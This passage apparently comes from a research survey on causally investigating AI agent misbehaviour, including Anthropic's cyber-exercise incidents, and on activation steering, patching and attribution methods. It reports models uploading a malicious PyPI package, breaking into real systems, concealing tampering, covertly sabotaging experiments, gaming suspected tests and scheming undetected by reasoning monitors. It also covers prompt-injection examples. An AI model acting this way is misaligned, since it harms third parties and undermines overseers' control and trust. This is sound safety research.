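These categories describe what Claude did, and each could have several motives. For example, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide and described "seeing someone matching the description". The model can't have seen anyone. It might have been testing the form with invented text, playing a witness, or doing what it took to be its task.

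Anthropic ran more extensive causal tests on earlier and more serious incidents, and published the results in September 2026. The incidents occurred during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a secret. They were told in the instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The episodes lasted up to about 2,000 actions.

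In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attack to this belief, which would make the attack a mistake.

To test this explanation, the investigators showed other instances of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the surrounding history. These instances judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

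The investigators then returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload, added evidence that the system was real, and resampled the next five turns. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of continuations with or without the added evidence. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of continuations.

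The model's own recent actions also seemed to keep it going. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, but in only 40% when three more turns followed the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out a similar attack for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional company's. The investigators resampled the model's actions after adding different information.

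| Information added | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| none | 69% |
| a record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| a notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already had that information. Evidence that the model lacked permission sharply reduced the attacks. With the notice, nearly all the remaining access consisted of reading pages or data.

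Resampling also changed the interpretation of a third incident, in which an unreleased research model stopped attacking a company once it recognised the company as real. The original transcript suggests a cautious agent, but when the investigators resampled from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, and in none when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one.

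Anthropic has since withdrawn its strong claims about what the models believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the assigned task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. This explanation doesn't fit neatly into either misalignment or mistake as defined earlier, because an agent that could have recognised the harm but explained the evidence away neither clearly knew it was doing wrong nor simply failed to notice.

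In the tests' longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tools, so the results depend partly on its predictions. Every continuation also started with the tested model's earlier actions already in place, so the experiments are better at showing what would have stopped the models at a late stage than why they got that far.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. A full explanation would also have to account for the 34 runs in which the model did not do this.

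### What an edit changes

An edit to the environment may change more than the investigator intended. Changing the product in the investor email so that it tracks vehicles instead of people reduces the moral problem, but it also reduces the risk of a lawsuit or scandal that could harm investors. The drop from 65% to 35% may therefore overstate the role of ethics.

The same edit may also have removed too little. Singh and colleagues checked this by having the model justify its changes to the email again. It no longer cited human rights, but it still cited ethics in general in 26% of runs, so ethics may also have motivated some of the remaining warnings. Such checks reveal some faults in an edit but don't correct them. Changing a factor gradually, as with the number of type errors, is often more convincing because an accidental side effect is less likely to produce the same smooth trend.

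Even a clean edit can leave several motives possible. In one AISI environment, a user asks the agent to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. This could mean that the models put their own goals first, but Järviniemi and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models had often asked the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a disputed decision. Separating the two explanations would take another experiment, for example one in which the user answers the question and the agent has to act.

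Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and similar behaviour in models draw stronger conclusions than their observations support, partly because their concepts are vague and their causal tests insufficient. Forensic investigations answer the criticism about causal tests better than the one about vague concepts, since they test causes but still rely on words such as "laziness" and "deception".

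### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from usual, and not necessarily better. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misaligned action a scenario was testing for and then deliberately took it.

Investigators often compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a test in fewer than 10% of runs and added warnings at nearly the same rate in both groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the simulated AI company, and covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and four of the other eight. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because signs of a test can affect a model that never mentions them, as in Montoya and colleagues' experiment.

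The factor under investigation can itself make a model suspect it is being tested. In three recent Claude models, goal conflict as much as doubled the odds that the model would mention a test. Some of the effect of goal conflict on behaviour could therefore come from this suspicion rather than the conflict itself.

Mythos 5 made the opposite error by treating a real network as a simulation. To learn how the model handled evidence that it was on the real internet, the investigators had to vary that evidence and watch what the model did, because making a test more realistic would not by itself have revealed this.

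### Reasoning that investigators can't use

The forensic protocol starts from the model's written reasoning, which may be hidden, uninformative or misleading. For many of the models in the AISI study, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning or no access to it. Ruan and colleagues found agents that schemed through their actions without any sign of it in their reasoning. When Anthropic tested new software that monitors models' reasoning, the software would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that the environment was simulated.

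When an agent's reasoning is unreadable, investigators can still change its environment, since they only have to measure what it does, but it is hard to know what to change. R1 had written that it and its previous instance were the same model and should be consistent, which led Singh and colleagues to test whether it was being loyal to that instance. Without that clue, they might well have tested only R1's views on autonomous weapons. Software that could reliably answer yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to think of the right question.

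### Whether a model has a motive

"Motive" may be the wrong word for what drives a language model. One part of the network might produce a harmful action while another represents it as wrong, and the model might treat something as true at one point in the text and false at another. If so, there may be no single answer to what the model wanted.

Investigators can avoid this problem by using "motive" in a weaker sense, to mean a simple factor that helps predict behaviour in many situations. Such a motive doesn't require human-like feelings or a consistent self, but it should apply beyond the scenario where they found it.

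Loyalty to its previous instance meets this standard fairly well as an explanation of R1's concealment. When Singh and colleagues attributed the tampering to a developer instead of the previous instance, R1's concealment fell about sixfold, while concealment by the other models they tested fell at most twofold. R1 also concealed more for its previous instance when the reason for the tampering was surveillance or the model's own retirement rather than weapons.

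Legality is a less useful explanation of Kimi K2.5's behavior, because knowing that the model responds to it would have let Singh and colleagues predict the direction of its effects but not their size. A statement that the company's operations were lawful reduced warnings by nine percentage points in the original scenario, and by at most nine in a scenario about marketing nicotine to young adults. When the company instead helped a government move people off their land, a general statement that its operations were lawful reduced warnings by 29 points, from 62% to 33%, while citing specific laws reduced them by only 16. The researchers could not explain the difference.

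## Intervening on the model's internal activations

The interventions so far changed what an agent read, wrote or did. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also change its activations while it computes an action. They can patch in an activation from another run, or steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations to push its behaviour in one direction. Both techniques work well within a single forward pass but are harder to apply to a whole episode.

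### Three obstacles in an episode

Patching requires two prompts that line up position by position. Suppose an investigator wants to patch the refund episode with activations from a run without the planted instruction. Deleting the instruction shifts the position of every later token. If the agent then reads the returns policy in one run and issues the refund in the other, the two histories contain different tool results, and most positions in one have no counterpart in the other.

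*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) avoids this by patching only the agent's first turn. The agent searches a codebase, and the two prompts differ in one line, which points to the right location in one prompt and a wrong location in the other. The line has the same number of tokens in both. Even so, the patches failed a preset check in two Gemma models, though they passed it in three Qwen3 models. The Gemma models feed information about each token into every layer, so patching one layer doesn't fully replace that information.

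A patch at one decision also affects later decisions through the text and the environment. If a patch at step 2 makes the support agent refuse the refund, the refusal enters the history and the database records no payment. Later steps respond to both, although nobody edited their activations. Later tokens can also draw on the altered values if the server reuses its stored results for the earlier text, but not if it processes the history again.

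Steering doesn't need a second run, but investigators usually apply it at every token, so it can alter every decision in the episode. A vector meant to make the support agent refuse refunds might also stop it from looking up the order. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which steers agents in teams, warns that indiscriminate steering can disturb behaviour that needed no correction. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the greatest steering strength that keeps the next-token probabilities within a chosen KL divergence of the unsteered model's. This limits the change at each token, but small changes can still add up over many steps.

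### Freezing one decision

An investigator can avoid most of these problems by editing activations at only one decision. They restore the state before step k, leave the history unchanged, edit the activations while the model computes its next action, and sample that action many times. They then execute each sampled action and let the unedited model continue to the end. The sampled actions show whether the edited activations influence the choice, and the continuations show whether the choice affects the outcome. As a control, the investigator adds a random vector of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might change what the agent does.

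In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) carried out the first half of this design. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with a special token, so its first token shows whether it is calling a tool or replying in text. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs, at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt. They could use the resulting vector at any point in an episode because every prompt has a last position.

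They tested it on customer-service episodes from τ²-bench, with histories of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 available tools.

| Edit | Decisions tested | Decisions changed | Changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector where the model would have replied in text | 200 | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Subtract the vector where the model would have called a tool | 200 | 36.7% | 1.5% |

A vector derived from short coding requests thus influenced decisions in long conversations on another subject. Gong and colleagues also traced the tendency to call tools to the part of the prompt that shows how to format a tool call. With the full prompt, Qwen3-8B called a tool on about 85% of neutrally worded requests. Without that part, it almost never did. A verb such as "discuss" activates features that suppress this tendency, while "write" has little effect on it.

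The experiment recorded only the first token, so it doesn't show whether the model chose a suitable tool or completed the task. More tool calls may not improve results. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering raised or lowered tool use in five models, but the extra calls made results worse in most settings.

A yes-or-no measure can also hide which option a model chooses after its decision changes. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, gave models four options: call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. In 87 test cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering changed 52 of these decisions, of which 38 became correct and 14 became a different mistake.

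Steering can also make correct decisions wrong. Li and Li used a classifier to steer only the inputs that the model seemed likely to get wrong. In another model, Phi-3.5, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but the classifier also selected 93 decisions that were already right, and steering made 52 of them wrong. Steering with random vectors gave a net gain of 14, so part of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right direction.

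Even a short command contains several decisions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) patched activations between pairs of prompts from agent episodes and measured the probability of a command to move a particular file. Patching the last token of the prompt affected only the choice of the command "mv", while patching the command's own tokens affected only the file name. In Qwen3-8B, the file name accounted for 73% of the combined effect, so patching only the last prompt token would have missed most of it.

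Following an edit's effects to the end of a run is easier when the model uses no tools. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches a model's activations as it reads a prompt, lets it write up to 4,096 tokens, and checks whether the answer now follows an instruction that the model broke without the patch. None of these experiments edits one decision and then runs the agent with live tools to the end of its task, so they show that activations can influence a choice, but not how much that choice affects the episode.

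### Steering over several turns

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested steering over longer agent episodes. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B worked on 50 scenarios for up to five turns each, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user questions. Yap built steering vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference) and applied them at different strengths and in different ways, for a total of 1,800 runs.

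The autonomy vector had the clearest effect. At medium strength, it cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At higher strengths, the agent stopped calling tools.

All five vectors made the agent score as more autonomous and less deferential, and Yap concludes that they mainly affect one general tendency to act independently. The scoring exaggerates this, because an agent counted as autonomous if it never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing. The risk vector reduced questions to the user without increasing other tool calls. In the condition Yap reports for it, the agent called no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering.

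The autonomy vector worked when Yap applied it while the model read its prompt, but it had no detectable effect when applied only during text generation. This model therefore seems to choose between asking and acting while it reads the prompt, so an investigator should edit the activations before the agent starts to write.

Yap's runs still don't show how editing one decision affects an episode, because the steering continued throughout. The tool results came from a stored set, so the agent's actions couldn't change its environment. Yap counted tool calls but didn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks.

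### Information that doesn't control the action

Researchers often read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect specific information in them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it. In Yap's experiment, the probes for risk and for tool use were almost equally accurate and read the same layer. Steering with the tool-use vector increased tool calls, while steering with the risk vector only suppressed behaviour.

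*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) found a similar gap between what a probe could decode and what patching changed in the agent's behavior. Agents often use a value from one tool result, such as an order number, in a later call. A probe on Qwen3-32B identified which calls depended on which with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 from the positions of the calls alone. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The study then patched activations between 80 pairs of episodes that differed in one such dependency. The probe's reading at a later, unpatched point shifted slightly, but the agent's next tool call never changed.

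Editing the text can work better than editing activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning, made an edit and forced it to choose a direction at once:

- Adding a sentence that declared the model's second choice correct changed the direction in every case where the model was less than 70% likely to choose its eventual action. When it was at least 95% likely, the sentence still worked 62.5% of the time.
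- Steering the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended direction in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random vector.
- Replacing those activations completely with ones from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

The activation edits may have had so little effect because the model still had access to the rest of its reasoning. Forcing an immediate choice also favours the inserted sentence, because the model cannot reason further before choosing. In the blackmail experiment, where models could keep reasoning, handwritten sentences expressing doubt had little effect.

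Reading a model's activations can narrow down which ones to change. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) started with about two million features inside a model. Removing each one separately would have taken far too long, so they used the model's gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to bad responses. They then steered the model with the top 100 features to test their effects. Many of these features made responses more or less misaligned, and they did so more often than features chosen only because their activations differed most between a misaligned model and a normal one. The experiment used single responses, but the same two stages of estimating and then testing could select edits for a frozen decision in an episode.

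### CHIVE and the value of reading activations

If reading tools revealed why a model did something, they should help an investigator predict what would change its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that explains unexpected behaviour through prompt edits. It has four stages:

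1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model reads the answers and flags an unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers each time, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

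In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly treated "max" as the function's upper limit. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused nearly all of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE had already measured the answer. In some conditions, Opus could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the studied model's activations:

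- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features.

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was similar with Qwen3-8B as the studied model, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions.

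The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. These descriptions sometimes helped Opus, as with the misleading parameter names, but they also misled it at times.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could change the model's activations would be running something close to the experiment itself. Their result therefore covers only reading activations and leaves open how informative changing them would be.

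The blog version of *Would This Change Your Answer?* gives two main reasons for caution. First, most of the behaviours studied were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Second, AI companies use these tools differently. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use them where nobody can check the answer, often to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". That belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without it, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

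The result also provides limited evidence about long episodes, because only about 9% of the prompts in the main dataset came from transcripts with tools or system prompts, and each answer could contain at most 500 tokens.

Reading tools might suggest a cause that nobody had considered, even if they can't confirm it. But in four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had done this, investigators could probably have thought of the cause without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and the models named the same cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

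CHIVE's results were more useful as training data. After training on them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B became much better at predicting how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and about matched Opus 4.8. The improvement doesn't seem to come from special insight into themselves, because in a separate test with two small models, a model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did.

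### Tracing an action by its probability

An investigator can also look for the cause of an action in the probabilities the model assigns to it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide an agent's history into components C_1, C_2 and so on, such as a user message, a thought or a tool result. They add these to the prompt one by one and measure how much each raises the log-probability of the recorded action a:

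g_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_{i−1}).

They then score each sentence in the components with the largest gains. One part of the score is how much the log-probability drops when they delete the sentence. The other is the log-probability given only that sentence, minus the log-probability given the history so far. The history's own term cancels when they add the two parts, leaving

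score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | history without s).

In one episode, an agent read an email containing a planted instruction and sent private address data to a stranger. The email had the largest gain, and the planted instruction scored highest within it.

The method can miss a cause that acts through a later step. In the refund episode, the call to the refund tool is unlikely until the agent has written down its decision, so the decision gets most of the credit and the planted instruction gets little. Something similar may have happened in one of Qian and colleagues' examples, where a fitness agent recommended gentle exercise because of a user's knee injury. The largest gain went to the agent's earlier reply about the injury, not to the user's message reporting it.

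Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight episodes they had selected, with Llama-3.1-70B as the agent. Five people marked the sentences they thought had led to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among these sentences 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deleting each sentence in turn.

These figures measure agreement with human readers, not causal effects. Qian and colleagues intervened on the prompt by deleting sentences, but only to recalculate the probability of the recorded action. They did not remove the top-ranked sentence and let the agent choose again.
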